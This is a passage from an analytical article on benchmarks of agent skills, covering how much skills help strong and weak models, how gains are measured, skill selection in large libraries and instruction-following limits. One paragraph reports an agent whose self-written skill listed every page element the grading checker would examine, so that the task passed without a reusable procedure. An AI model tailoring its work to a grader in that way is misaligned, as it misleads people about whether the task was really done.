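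The calculation also doesn't prove that weak models use skills as well as strong ones. Both models gained about six points, but Opus had less left to gain. Skills cut the requirements Opus missed by 29% (5.9 of 20.2 points) and those Haiku missed by only 16% (5.7 of 35.7). Opus may well be better at following skills, but the large difference in strict gains is weak evidence for this, because strict scoring would produce much of that difference anyway.

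### How reliable the scores are

Li and colleagues compared the judge's decisions with a human's on 50 tasks. The two agreed on 96% of 941 decisions, about as often as two runs of the judge agreed. All the decisions were about Opus's work, so they don't show whether the judge is equally accurate on the weaker models' work.

A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, was much stricter. It ranked the three models it graded in the same order but cut Opus's strict score with skills from 52% to 30% on those 50 tasks. Gains in points changed moderately, and ratios changed a great deal:

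| Strict scores on 50 tasks | GPT-5.5 as judge | Gain in points | Ratio | Sonnet 5.5 as judge | Gain in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28% → 52% | 24 | 1.9 | 12% → 30% | 18 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 16% → 20% | 4 | 1.3 | 2% → 8% | 6 | 4.0 |

With Sonnet as judge, Gemini went from one successful task to four, a ratio of 4.0. Starting with two successes instead of one would have halved that ratio, which is why ratios are unreliable for very weak models. The near-equal ratios across all 842 tasks are based on larger numbers, but on only one judge.

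Two experts also rated the quality of 100 of the tasks and 1,611 of the requirements on a scale from 1 to 5. Their overall averages were 4.46 and 4.53, and 95.9% of their paired ratings differed by no more than one point. The 95.9% figure is weak evidence of agreement, because two people who mostly give fours and fives will almost always be within a point of each other. The audit still suggests that the tasks were realistic and solvable.

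A more serious limitation is that the tasks are designed to bring out a skill's effect. A model wrote the user's requests under instructions to use the skill's own terms without explaining them. An agent that had read the skill would understand what the terms required, while one that hadn't would read them as ordinary language and drift from those requirements. The instructions describe this gap as "the whole point". The same model drafted the requirements by comparing what a strong agent did with and without the skill, and two experts then revised them. The gains are therefore probably larger than the same skills would bring on ordinary requests. Requirements based on a strong agent's behaviour might also suit other strong agents better, though Li and colleagues didn't test for that. They did leave GPT models out of the comparison, because GPT-5.5 had produced the tasks.

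### Which measure fits which decision

Strict scores and the gain in points are the useful measures for someone who needs finished work. On 1,000 tasks like these, skills would give a company 192 more finished tasks from Opus and 58 more from Haiku. Both models finish 1.9 times as many tasks with skills, but Haiku would still leave 874 unfinished.

The ratio is more useful when the company can cheaply recognise a failure and try again. With skills, Haiku goes from one success in about 15 attempts to one in 8, which roughly halves the number of attempts each success takes. Retrying helps only if the failures are partly a matter of luck, because it can't help with a task the model fails every time.

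Normalized gain suits a manager whose staff have to fix whatever the agent gets wrong. Skills would cut the number of tasks needing repair by a quarter with Opus and by 6% with Haiku. If the staff check every result anyway and can quickly fix one or two missed requirements, the loose score is a better guide to their workload. By that score, the skills reduce the work by similar amounts for all eight models.

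When a company is considering replacing a strong model with a weaker one, the share of the gap that skills close is an erratic measure if the two models start close together. Sonnet's gain from skills is 201% of its original gap to Opus, mostly because that gap was only 6.7 points. Success rates are easier to interpret, provided the company compares both models with skills. Sonnet with skills beats Opus without them, 28.5% to 21.7%, but the company can give Opus the same skills, and Opus then reaches 40.9%.

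## What tests across many models found

SkillForgeBench compared eight models. Two other tests covered more than twice as many combinations of model and harness, and the strongest model did not gain the most from external skills in either test.

### Eighteen combinations on 87 tasks

The current version of SkillsBench, by Li and colleagues, tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks. Each combination attempted every task three times with skills and three times without, for a total of 9,396 runs. Most of the tasks would take a human specialist one to four hours, and nearly a third would take longer. In the runs with skills, the agent's container holds the right skills, but the request never mentions them. A script then tests the files the agent produced. Some scripts give partial credit, but this makes little difference, since the share of runs with complete solutions rose from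 31.3% without skills to 47.7% with them.

The mean pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. The table lists eight of the combinations, all in the OpenHands harness, ordered by baseline.

| Model | Without skills | With skills | Gain in points | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.7% | 54.1% | 8.4 | 16% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.1% | 48.2% | 7.1 | 12% |
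| GLM 5.1 | 32.7% | 58.4% | 25.7 | 38% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.9% | 41.4% | 11.5 | 16% |
| MiniMax M3 | 29.7% | 53.0% | 23.3 | 33% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 18.1% | 34.9% | 16.8 | 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.0% | 20.1% | 4.1 | 5% |
| Mean of all 18 | 33.9% | 50.5% | 16.6 | 26% |

Every combination gained between 4.1 and 25.7 points. The average gain partly reflects how Li and colleagues chose the material. They excluded tasks that an agent could solve without guidance, and their skills average 10.1 out of 12 on their own quality scale, compared with 6.2 for public skills. A company that uses typical skills for everyday work should expect smaller gains. But all the models were tested on the same tasks with the same skills, so the differences between them are still informative.

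### Low baselines and large gains

If a model needed a certain general ability before skills could help it, models with low baselines should gain less. Across the 18 rows, the correlation between baseline and gain is about −0.03 (own calculation from the published scores), so a model's baseline was almost useless for predicting its gain. With so few rows, the 95% range for the correlation runs from about −0.5 to 0.45, and a moderate relationship in either direction remains possible.

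GPT-5.4 mini and MiniMax M3 had almost the same baseline, but M3 gained twice as much. At the bottom of the table, the baselines of M2.7 and Flash Lite were 2.1 points apart, and M2.7 gained four times as much as Flash Lite.

Flash Lite is the best candidate for a model below the floor. If we treat its runs as independent, the margin of error on its gain is about 6.6 points either way, so the true gain could be zero. M2.7's result suggests that a low baseline alone does not explain Flash Lite's result. Flash Lite also strongly affects the overall correlation between baseline and gain. Without it, the correlation across the other 17 rows is about −0.33, so models with lower baselines in those rows tended to gain slightly more.

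In many cases in the same results, skills made up for lower ability. With skills, M3 passed 53.0% of tasks, slightly more than the 51.5% that GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the test, passed without them. Eight of the 16 combinations that used a model other than GPT-5.5 scored above 51.5% with skills. M2.7 with skills did better than ten other combinations without them, though sometimes by only about a point. Flash Lite with skills did better only than M2.7 without them.

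When GPT-5.5 also has the skills, it reaches 67.3%, 14.3 points ahead of M3. Without skills, the two models were 21.8 points apart, so the skills narrowed the gap between them, but they widened the gap between GPT-5.5 and Flash Lite from 35.5 points to 47.2.

The first version of the benchmark, from February 2026, covered only seven combinations and 84 tasks. Li and colleagues reported that a smaller model with skills could beat a larger one without them. Claude Haiku 4.5 with skills passed 27.7% of tasks, while Claude Opus 4.5 without them passed 22.0%. But Opus 4.5 with skills passed 45.3%, and the gap between the two models was wider when both had skills (17.6 points) than when neither did (11.0 points). The current version no longer includes either model, so its results neither confirm nor contradict these findings.

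### Differences between harnesses and subjects

Three models ran both in OpenHands and in their own maker's harness, and all three gained more in the latter:

| Model | Gain in OpenHands | Gain in the maker's harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15.8 points | 19.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11.1 points | 18.2 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.0 points | 24.8 points |

Gemini may have gained more in Google's harness than in OpenHands partly because it opened a skill in 90.4% of its runs in Google's harness but only 54.0% in OpenHands. This can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 4.7 gained more in Claude Code than in OpenHands despite opening skills slightly less often in Claude Code. The weaker models ran only in OpenHands. Some might have gained more in a harness built for them, so a small gain in this test does not necessarily show a limit of the model.

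The subject of a task affects how much skills help even more than the harness does. In the first version, which breaks down the results by subject, skills raised the pass rate from 1.0% to 42.9% on manufacturing tasks and from 34.2% to 86.1% on healthcare tasks. The gains were smaller in mathematics, from 41.3% to 47.3%, and in software engineering, from 34.4% to 38.9%. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to training, which includes plenty of mathematics and code but little about factory workflows or handling clinical data.

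*SkillBuffBench* summarizes SkillsBench as finding that skills lowered the average pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. The largest losses Li and colleagues discuss are 7.4 points, or 4 of 54 runs, which could easily be chance. When they read the runs, they found agents using heavy optimization methods in place of simpler ones, as in the exam-scheduling example, and skills that required a framework the agent could not debug.

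### Tasks that no model solved alone

The results for single tasks are more direct evidence of whether a model can carry out a procedure it could not have worked out. Each of the 18 combinations ran every task three times without skills and three times with them, so each task has 54 runs in each condition. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Task | Successes without skills, of 54 | Successes with skills, of 54 |
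|---|---|---|
| Replaying a language model's prefix cache | 1 | 51 |
| Detecting network intrusions | 0 | 44 |
| Reporting on hedge fund filings | 0 | 37 |
| Finding stations at risk of flooding | 1 | 37 |
| Scheduling jobs in a factory | 0 | 30 |

These gains can't all come from the strongest models. Each combination can contribute at most three successes per task, so the 44 successes in detecting intrusions must come from at least 15 of the 18 combinations. On the prefix-cache task, only three runs with skills failed, so at most one combination failed every time, and at least one of the two weakest models, M2.7 and Flash Lite, must have succeeded at least once.

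How much the models had to do themselves depended on what each skill contained. In the flood task, the agent had to use river flow records to find the stations where floods were likely. Without a skill, agents set simple thresholds or fitted the wrong probability distribution. The skill named the distribution that American government hydrologists use, the Log-Pearson Type III, and gave the exact function calls. The agent still had to load the data, call the functions and interpret the results, which most models can do. In the factory task, agents without the skill ignored the hours when machines were down for maintenance. The skill explained how to turn such constraints into a problem that a standard solver can handle.

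Other skills left less for the model to do. Li and colleagues examined the ten tasks with the largest gains and found that the skills for the prefix-cache and hedge fund tasks included a ready script with suitable settings. The critique of an earlier version had found the hedge fund script closely tailored to its task. Some skills also supplied the file format or the mathematical property that the checking script tests. Without the skill, an agent might have understood such a task well and still failed to guess what the checker required.

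The single-task results are strong evidence that even fairly weak models can use methods they didn't come up with, at least when the missing part is short and the rest is routine. They are much weaker evidence that a model can follow a long prose procedure in which every step is unfamiliar.

*Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) classified how skills had affected agents in a different set of experiments. In 65.7% of cases, the skill steadied the agent's actions by giving it a fixed procedure to follow. It supplied a missing fact in only 4.5%. This seems to conflict with the flood task, where success depended heavily on the name of a distribution, but the skills came from different sources. Li and colleagues had experts curate their skills for specialised work, while the skills that Jiang and colleagues describe turn noisy records of earlier runs into procedures.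 A skill made from an agent's earlier runs is less likely to contain something the agent could never have known.

### Skills that agents wrote for themselves

Li and colleagues also tested whether agents could write useful skills themselves. An agent first read the task and used Anthropic's skill-creator, a skill for writing skills, to write instructions without solving the task. In a separate session, a fresh agent then attempted the task with the new skill instead of the curated one.

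| Combination | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

All three agents did worse with skills they had devised themselves than with none, and much better with the curated ones. An audit of selected runs makes it harder to conclude from this that models can execute skills they cannot devise.

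In Codex and Gemini CLI, 10 of the 12 runs in the audit never mentioned the self-written skills, so the content of those skills can't explain the outcome. In Claude Code, the two sessions shared one container, and writing the skill could interfere with the task. When the task was to convert a 3D model to another file format, the first agent converted it correctly but saved the result in a temporary folder, because its instructions were not to solve the task. The run ended before either agent had produced the required file.

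Some of the skills were wrong. For a task about calculating an object's mass from a 3D scan, the agent wrote that the measurements were in millimetres and included a script to convert them. Both runs that used the script got the mass wrong by a factor of a thousand. The curated skill included a warning against this assumption. However, ten days later Li and colleagues changed the checking script to accept the millimetre interpretation as well.

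The clearest success for a self-written skill came on a task about a web page whose layout kept shifting. The agent passed every time with the self-written skill and never with the curated one. But it had written the skill in the container where the grading took place, and the skill listed every page element that the checker would examine, so it was not really a reusable procedure either.

Li and colleagues picked the runs in their audit because the differences between conditions were extreme, so we can't use the audit to estimate how common each cause was. The first version of the benchmark gives some idea of how much the setup matters. In that version, a single agent wrote down the relevant procedures before solving the task, and the average loss was only 1.3 points. Many of the procedures were too vague to help, such as advice to "use pandas for data processing" without saying how. In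 specialised fields, agents often didn't recognise that they needed a special method.

The two versions together suggest that models are poor at writing a good procedure before they have tried the work, though an agent without a skill can still find a method by trial and error during the task. The later experiment used three of the stronger models in the benchmark, so it isn't evidence of what a weak model can execute. Better evidence comes from the tasks that no agent solved without a skill but most could solve with one.

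### A thousand tasks from 500 public skills

*A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (June 2026) comes from Tessl, a company that runs a registry of skills. The researchers took about 500 public skills and had AI agents use the text to write roughly 1,000 tasks. They tested 19 combinations of model and harness on these tasks, with roughly one attempt per task in each condition. Unlike Li and colleagues, they told the agent when it had relevant skills, so it didn't have to find them itself.

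Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded every solution twice, once for whether it achieved the goal and once for whether it followed the skill's instructions. The overall score is the average of the two. Half of it therefore measures whether the solution followed the skill's instructions, and the paper calls the improvement "expected by construction". Across the 19 combinations, the average gain was 25.2 points for following instructions and 5.5 for achieving the goal (own calculation), so more than four fifths of the overall gain came from following instructions.

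| Model | Following instructions, without → with skill | Achieving the goal, without → with skill | Overall gain in points | Normalized gain on the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.8 → 88.0 | 93.3 → 97.5 | 16.2 | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 → 85.9 | 89.8 → 97.0 | 22.1 | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.6 → 75.3 | 85.3 → 93.0 | 19.7 | 52% |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.5 → 79.9 | 92.0 → 96.5 | 13.9 | 56% |
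| GPT-5.4 mini | 49.8 → 74.5 | 89.5 → 94.5 | 14.8 | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 40.8 → 70.4 | 85.3 → 93.4 | 18.9 | 55% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 30.4 → 46.8 | 66.0 → 66.0 | 8.2 | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 18.6 → 25.2 | 45.7 → 50.0 | 5.5 | 8% |

The paper concludes that skills have a larger effect on smaller models. In the GPT-5.4 family, the gain grows steadily as the models get smaller. In the Claude family, Sonnet and Haiku both gained more than Opus, but Haiku gained less than Sonnet. The pattern reverses for DeepSeek, where V4 Flash gained 16.5 points and the larger V4 Pro gained 18.4. Sonnet, which was also the judge, had the largest gain of any model. That may be a coincidence, but a second judge would have been a useful check.

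The larger models also had less room to improve. The last column shows normalized gains, calculated from the published scores. By this measure, Haiku and GPT-5.4 nano did about as well as the largest models in their families or slightly worse, which is a good result for small models.

The two Nemotron models differed from the others. Super missed a third of the goals without a skill, so it had room to improve. With a skill, it followed the instructions noticeably more often but achieved no more of the goals. This nearly fits the definition of a capability floor, although an average over 500 skills could hide some that helped and others that did harm. The researchers suspect that the models are too small or that their training included too little relevant data.

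Haiku with a skill scored 93.0 for achieving the goal, almost the same as Opus 4.8 without one, and cost $0.11 per task instead of $2.66. However, most models could already do most of what these tasks asked, and according to the paper, the tasks separate strong models poorly. The result therefore applies best to routine work where a cheap model is already nearly good enough. In SkillForgeBench, by contrast, Haiku closed only 39% of its gap to Opus.

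The gains also varied by kind of skill. Skills for media and file processing, which usually set out exact steps, raised instruction-following scores by 38.1 points. Skills for testing and code quality, which tend to state general principles, raised them by 16.7 points.

### Do weaker models gain more?

In a survey of changing skill libraries, Li grades the evidence for the main patterns from A to D. The claim that weaker models gain more gets a C, meaning that several benchmarks point the same way but no controlled experiment has isolated the cause. Li cites four systems as support. The main result for one of them is for a 30-billion-parameter model, which gained relatively more than the frontier model that served as its teacher.

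These studies also define gain in different ways, which alone can reverse the answer. Here are the correlations between baseline and gain for the 18 SkillsBench rows, all calculated from the same published scores:

| Measure of gain | Correlation with the baseline |
|---|---|
| Ratio of success rates | −0.56 |
| Gain in points | −0.03 |
| Normalized gain | 0.32 |

Skills helped the weaker models more when measured by the ratio, but helped the stronger models more when measured by normalized gain. Both results come partly from the formulas. The ratio divides by the baseline, so a gain looks large when the baseline is low, and normalized gain divides by the number of remaining failures, so a gain looks large when few failures remain.

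The choice of measure does not fully explain why the benchmarks differ. Measured in points, SkillForgeBench had a correlation of 0.97 between baseline and strict gain. SkillsBench also awards most of its credit for complete solutions, but it had no such correlation. The tasks probably account for much of the difference. SkillForgeBench tasks have many separate requirements, which favours models that were already close to meeting them all. Many SkillsBench tasks depend on one missing piece of knowledge, and a middling model can do the rest once it has that knowledge.

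The result also depends on which models are tested. In the Tessl test, baseline and overall gain have a correlation of about 0.63, which looks like amplification, but without the two Nemotron models it drops to about 0.18 (own calculations). Flash Lite has a similar effect on the correlation in SkillsBench. In both tests, the weakest models gained little, and among the others the baseline predicted little about the gain. A study that leaves out the weakest models could easily suggest there is no floor, while a study of only one strong and one very weak model could suggest amplification. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* compared three models and found that the same skills widened the gap between GPT and Qwen. Even with its best harness, Qwen passed only 24.5% of tasks with skills, against 54.0% for GPT.

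A model that gains a lot in one test does not necessarily gain a lot in another. Twelve models appear in both SkillsBench and the Tessl test, and their gains in the two correlate at only about 0.2 (own calculation, with matching harnesses where possible). Kimi K2.6 gained 20.6 points in SkillsBench but 7.1 in the Tessl test, where only Nemotron Nano gained less. Skills can also be unsuitable for weaker models. Lan and colleagues found that such models did worse with the original skills than with no skill in six of eight tests.

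Li also suggests that weaker models benefit most from advice that is widely useful but not obvious. Their supposed advantage may reverse with a library of rare, specialised skills, because they cannot reliably find the skill they need. Flash Lite fits this description to some extent. In SkillsBench, it opened a skill in only 46.4% of its runs, the lowest share of any combination. It passed 29.8% of those runs and about 12% of the others, though the tasks may have differed in difficulty. In the Tessl test, where it was told it had a relevant skill, it gained 13.0 points, compared with 4.1 in SkillsBench. But Gemini 3.1 Pro opened skills in only 54.0% of its runs in OpenHands and still gained 19.0 points, so failing to open skills explains at most part of Flash Lite's small gain in SkillsBench.

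## Choosing the right skill and following all its instructions

In SkillsBench, most agents usually opened a skill, but the right ones were easy to find. In ordinary use, an agent may have hundreds of skills installed, most of them irrelevant to the task. It has to find the right one and then follow every instruction in it that applies.

### How a similar skill displaces the right one

An agent has to choose a skill from its name and short description alone. *SkillBuffBench* explains that the harness also influences the choice, because it determines which folders to search, how to present the descriptions and how many fit in the context window.

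An agent can pass over a better skill for one whose description sounds closer to the request. *More Skills, Worse Agents?* (Song and Wei, 2026) describes a task about counting coins in a Mario video. The useful skills covered video conversion, image editing and counting objects. The library also included video-frame-extraction, a skill from other tasks, and the agent opened it in all 26 reported runs. This kind of mistake is hard to notice because the wrong skill still gives the agent plausible instructions for a slightly different job, whereas a call to the wrong tool often produces an error message.

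### Growing the library to 202 skills

Song and Wei measured how much less often an agent succeeds as its skill library grows. They used SkillsBench tasks whose skills had each raised the pass rate by at least 4 points when installed alone. That left 21 tasks for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 17 for the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model attempted its tasks with only the useful skills installed, then with libraries of 52, 102 and 202 skills that included the useful ones. The largest library combined the skills of all 88 tasks in the benchmark.

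| Model | Skills installed | Loss in pass rate | Opened only useful skills | Opened an unhelpful skill | Opened none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | Useful ones only | – | 80.9% | – | 19.1% |
| | 52 | 10 points | 74.5% | 2.3% | 23.2% |
| | 102 | 22 points | 47.8% | 5.6% | 46.5% |
| | 202 | 26 points | 29.3% | 4.8% | 65.9% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Useful ones only | – | 97.5% | – | 2.5% |
| | 52 | 6 points | 87.7% | 5.5% | 6.8% |
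| | 102 | 5 points | 84.8% | 9.2% | 5.9% |
| | 202 | 15 points | 81.4% | 14.0% | 4.5% |

Each run falls into one of three groups: the agent opened only useful skills, opened at least one unhelpful skill, or opened none. The overall pass rate is therefore

P = π_useful · ρ_useful + π_unhelpful · ρ_unhelpful + π_none · ρ_none

where each π is a group's share of the runs and each ρ is the pass rate within that group. With only the useful skills installed, Haiku's pass rate was 0.81 × 0.43 + 0.19 × 0.12, or about 37%. With 202 skills it was 0.29 × 0.34 + 0.05 × 0 + 0.66 × 0.03, or about 12%. By the same calculation, Sonnet went from about 62% to 47%. Haiku lost two thirds of its successes and Sonnet lost a quarter.

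The formula also separates two causes of the loss. An agent may choose differently, which changes the shares, or it may do worse after making the same choice, perhaps because of the extra descriptions in its context. For Haiku, the change in choices accounts for 17 of the 26 points. Song and Wei call this effect "skill shadowing", but Haiku mostly stopped opening skills and was rarely diverted by an unhelpful one, while Sonnet kept opening skills and picked more unhelpful ones. Rewriting descriptions so that similar skills are easier to tell apart might therefore help Sonnet more, while Haiku may first need a firmer instruction to look for a skill.

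Averaged over both models, the largest library lowered performance by 21 points, of which 14 came from different choices and 7 from worse work after the same choice. Song and Wei conclude that selection is the main bottleneck. But the 95% range for the 7-point effect runs from −13 to 25 points, so a crowded context could still do considerable harm. Some of the counts are also inconsistent. One table lists at least 109 runs in which the agent opened an unhelpful skill first with the largest library, while the shares above imply only about 44.

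The weaker model lost more in this test, but it is too early to treat that as a general rule. The two models attempted different sets of tasks, and both come from Anthropic. Song and Wei's range for the loss, which allows for variation between tasks, is 9 to 43 points for Haiku and −11 to 41 for Sonnet, so nearly all of Haiku's range falls within Sonnet's.

*SkillBuffBench* should eventually provide a better comparison. It is designed to run 11 models in each of four harnesses, to separate differences between models from differences between harnesses. It also varies access to skills and tests every combination with and without memory of earlier successes. Memory matters because an agent that remembers how it solved a task may not need the skill, and its repeated attempts are no longer independent. With three repeats of each task, the design totals 3,168 runs. The researchers have published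 the design but no results yet. The benchmark also has only four tasks so far, two in materials science and two in biology, which is very few for conclusions about models in general.

### Borrowed skills and four attempts

A skill can change an agent's behaviour without making it more reliable, even when the agent doesn't have to choose the skill itself. In *XSkill*, Jiang, Su and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash practise on 100 tasks from each benchmark and turned its runs into a skill document and a collection of short tips. For each new task, their system selects the relevant tips, trims the document to what is needed and puts the result in the agent's prompt. They gave this material to two weaker open models, which attempted every task four times.

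| Model | Benchmark | Average success | Success in any of four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | VisualToolBench | 11.8% → 11.5% | 19.6% → 20.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | VisualToolBench | 11.1% → 10.3% | 18.7% → 19.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | MMSearch-Plus | 8.8% → 10.4% | 14.7% → 21.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | MMSearch-Plus | 10.0% → 13.1% | 19.9% → 24.2% |

On VisualToolBench, where agents use tools to answer questions about images, the average fell while the chance of at least one success rose. Both can happen if successes are spread over more tasks. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks four times each. Without the skill, it solves two tasks every time, so it succeeds in 8 of 40 attempts and solves 20% of the tasks at least once. With the skill, it solves three tasks twice each, so it succeeds in only 6 of 40 attempts but solves 30% of the tasks at least once.

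Jiang and colleagues suggest that the borrowed material interfered with the weaker models' own way of using tools but also encouraged them to explore. The larger Qwen model's tool calls rose from 3.8 to 5.1 per task. However, the drops in the average are only about 2 and 7 attempts out of 856, and the gains in the other measure are about two tasks out of 214, so chance could easily explain all of these changes. On MMSearch-Plus, a test of web search with images and text, both measures rose for both models.

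Borrowed skills can help much more than this. In *Explore, Execute, Evolve* (2026), a study of agents that control robots, Kimi K3 succeeded in 12% of its first attempts at simulated tasks. With skills from other agents, it succeeded in 42% to 66%, depending on which of four agents supplied them.

### From ten keywords to five thousand

An agent that has the right skill can still struggle if the skill contains too many instructions. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced a simple test of this called IFScale. The model has to write a business report that includes a list of exact words, and a program counts how many appear. The scores below are from July 2025 and are now out of date, but they show three different patterns of decline.

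| Model | 10 words | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 | Shape of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (high) | 100% | 99.6% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 62.8% | Steady, then a sharp drop |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 99.6% | 98.4% | 84.8% | 68.9% | Steady, then a sharp drop |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.0% | 98.8% | 95.4% | 74.0% | 48.9% | Roughly a straight line |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 99.6% | 94.8% | 72.9% | 52.7% | Roughly a straight line |
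| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 98.0% | 78.0% | 43.4% | 16.6% | 8.5% | Fast at first, then level |
| Llama 4 Scout | 100% | 54.4% | 27.2% | 9.3% | 6.7% | Fast at first, then level |

When asked to include ten words, the weakest models in the table did as well as the strongest. With 100, Llama 4 Scout included only about a quarter of the words, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed almost none. A trial with few required words can therefore hide a large difference between models. Most failures were omissions. With 500 required words, Llama 4 Scout left out a word about 35 times as often as it used a wrong form of it. When the list was of moderate length, models also missed words near the end more often than words near the start.

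Newer models do much better. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, a blog post by Arize, which sells software for monitoring agents, repeated the test in 2026 with lists of up to several thousand words. GPT-5.5 included about 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at around 750 and missed nearly half of them at 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half at 5,000, but the testers first had to remove words that triggered its safety filter.

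Arize concludes that skill files no longer need to be so short, but acknowledges that including keywords is only a stand-in for following instructions in general. The scoring is also generous. A model that includes 99% of 5,000 words still misses 50 of them, and a procedure with 50 missed steps would usually fail.

### Seven requirements at once

Models can follow far fewer instructions at once when the instructions are harder to satisfy and the scoring is strict. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, asked 15 models to write a short text that met between 1 and 12 requirements. A typical request is for an essay on renewable energy with exactly three paragraphs, no letter "e", no word longer than eight letters, and certain words included. A program checks every requirement, and an answer succeeds only if it meets them all.

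| Requirements at which success first falls below 50% | Models |
|---|---|
| 7 | GPT-5.5 |
| 6 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| 4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| 3 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| 2 | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-235B, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 3.1 70B, Grok 4.1 |
| 1 | Kimi K2.6 |

GPT-5.5 can thus include thousands of keywords and still fail more than half the time with seven requirements. The model has to attend to each keyword only once, and using one rarely makes another harder to include, whereas an exact paragraph count or a forbidden letter constrains the whole text. Vasileva found that with each added requirement, accuracy fell twice as much for requirements about structure as for requirements about words. It fell fastest where the model had to keep track of something as it wrote. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o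 showed a similar difference with single instructions, including required keywords 98% of the time but writing the required number of sentences only 73% of the time.

The chance of meeting any one requirement, averaged over the models, was close to

72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1)

where k is the number of requirements. With eight, this gives about 41%, and models met all eight only 5.7% of the time. Failures on different requirements were nearly independent, so there was no particular pair that authors could avoid combining. Changing the order made almost no difference either.

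These results don't translate directly into a maximum length for skills. The test includes requirements that few business procedures have, such as avoiding a letter of the alphabet, and some models lost marks for formatting. Kimi K2.6 put its answer between the required markers only 67% of the time, so the checker often had to grade its whole response. In SkillsBench, the same model gained far more from skills than Flash-Lite, which did better than most of the other models on this test. The test measures how well models satisfy many requirements in one piece of writing, whereas an agent working through a skill can often deal with them one after another.

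The limit for a single model also changes with the kind of instruction. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, gave GPT-4o mini, an older small model, a list of rules for replacing one word with another in a meaningless text. The model could follow 37 or 38 rules and still make 95% of the replacements correctly, but only 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing. In IFScale, the same model included 65.6% of the keywords when asked to include 50.

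### Instructions with conditions and exceptions

Company procedures contain conditions, exceptions and steps that must happen in a certain order. A refund policy might require an agent to approve small refunds, send large ones to a manager, and make an exception for damaged goods, but only after checking the date of purchase. The agent has to work out which instructions apply and then carry them out.

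*AGENTIF* (2025) tests models on instructions from real agent applications that average 1,723 words and about 12 requirements each. Instructions this long would fit well within the recommended limit for a SKILL.md file. The requirements include rules that apply only under certain conditions and rules for using tools. Even the best model met every requirement in fewer than 30% of the instructions, according to Kutomanov's review of such tests. The models tested are from early 2025 or before, so current ones would probably do better.

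AdvancedIF, a later test in the same review, gives a higher figure. It uses conversations written by experts, some governed by standing instructions like those a company gives its agent. Each conversation has up to 20 criteria, and the model passes only if it meets all of them. GPT-5 passed 77.9% of the conversations. But a judge model did the grading, and such judges can be far too lenient when there are many instructions. In *When Instructions Multiply*, the success rate with ten instructions was 65.7% when a judge model graded the responses, but 21.3% when a program checked the requirements. When testing a long skill, it is therefore safer to have a program check whatever it can.

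Models also follow instructions less reliably as a conversation gets longer. Kutomanov describes SEQUOR, a test in which models must follow rules about style, language or format over a 50-turn conversation. Accuracy fell by more than 11% with one rule and by more than 38% with several. An agent that reads a skill once and then runs dozens of commands may have a similar problem.

### Finding out which demand the model failed

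The run log is the easiest place to start, because it records whether the agent opened the right skill. If the agent didn't, the tester can put the full text of that skill directly in the prompt and repeat the same tasks. A large improvement means the model could use the skill but couldn't find it.

If the model still fails, the next step is to cut the skill down to the part that the task needs. The office worker's spreadsheet skill might contain 40 instructions about charts, pivot tables, formatting and formulas, of which only six matter for repairing totals. Here is how a small model might do over 40 runs (the numbers are invented):

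| What the model gets | Successful runs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The whole library | 4 of 40 | – |
| The full spreadsheet skill in the prompt | 12 of 40 | It often failed to find the skill |
| Only the six relevant instructions | 28 of 40 | The full skill was too much at once |

The model can evidently carry out the six instructions, since it succeeds most of the time when given nothing else. Its failures with the longer version came from the amount of other material it had to handle. If the short version had also produced 12 successes, the cause would be something else, perhaps a step the model can't perform or one the skill leaves out.

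The person who shortens the skill does part of the model's work by deciding which instructions apply. To test whether length alone is the problem, the tester can replace the 34 deleted instructions with an equal length of irrelevant text that contains no instructions. If the model succeeds with this version too, the extra instructions caused its difficulty, not the amount of text. The tester should also delete whole instructions without rewording the rest, because clearer wording could itself help the model.

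In the XSkill tests, the Qwen models didn't have to search a library for a skill, and the system had already trimmed the skill to each task. Their average on VisualToolBench still didn't improve, so neither the choice of skill nor surplus instructions is likely to be the main reason. Trimming appeared to help Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, a little. Its average fell from 30.5% to 29.0% without the step that adapts the skill to the task, but that step also works the tips into the text, so the difference doesn't measure trimming alone.

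### Remedies and what they cost

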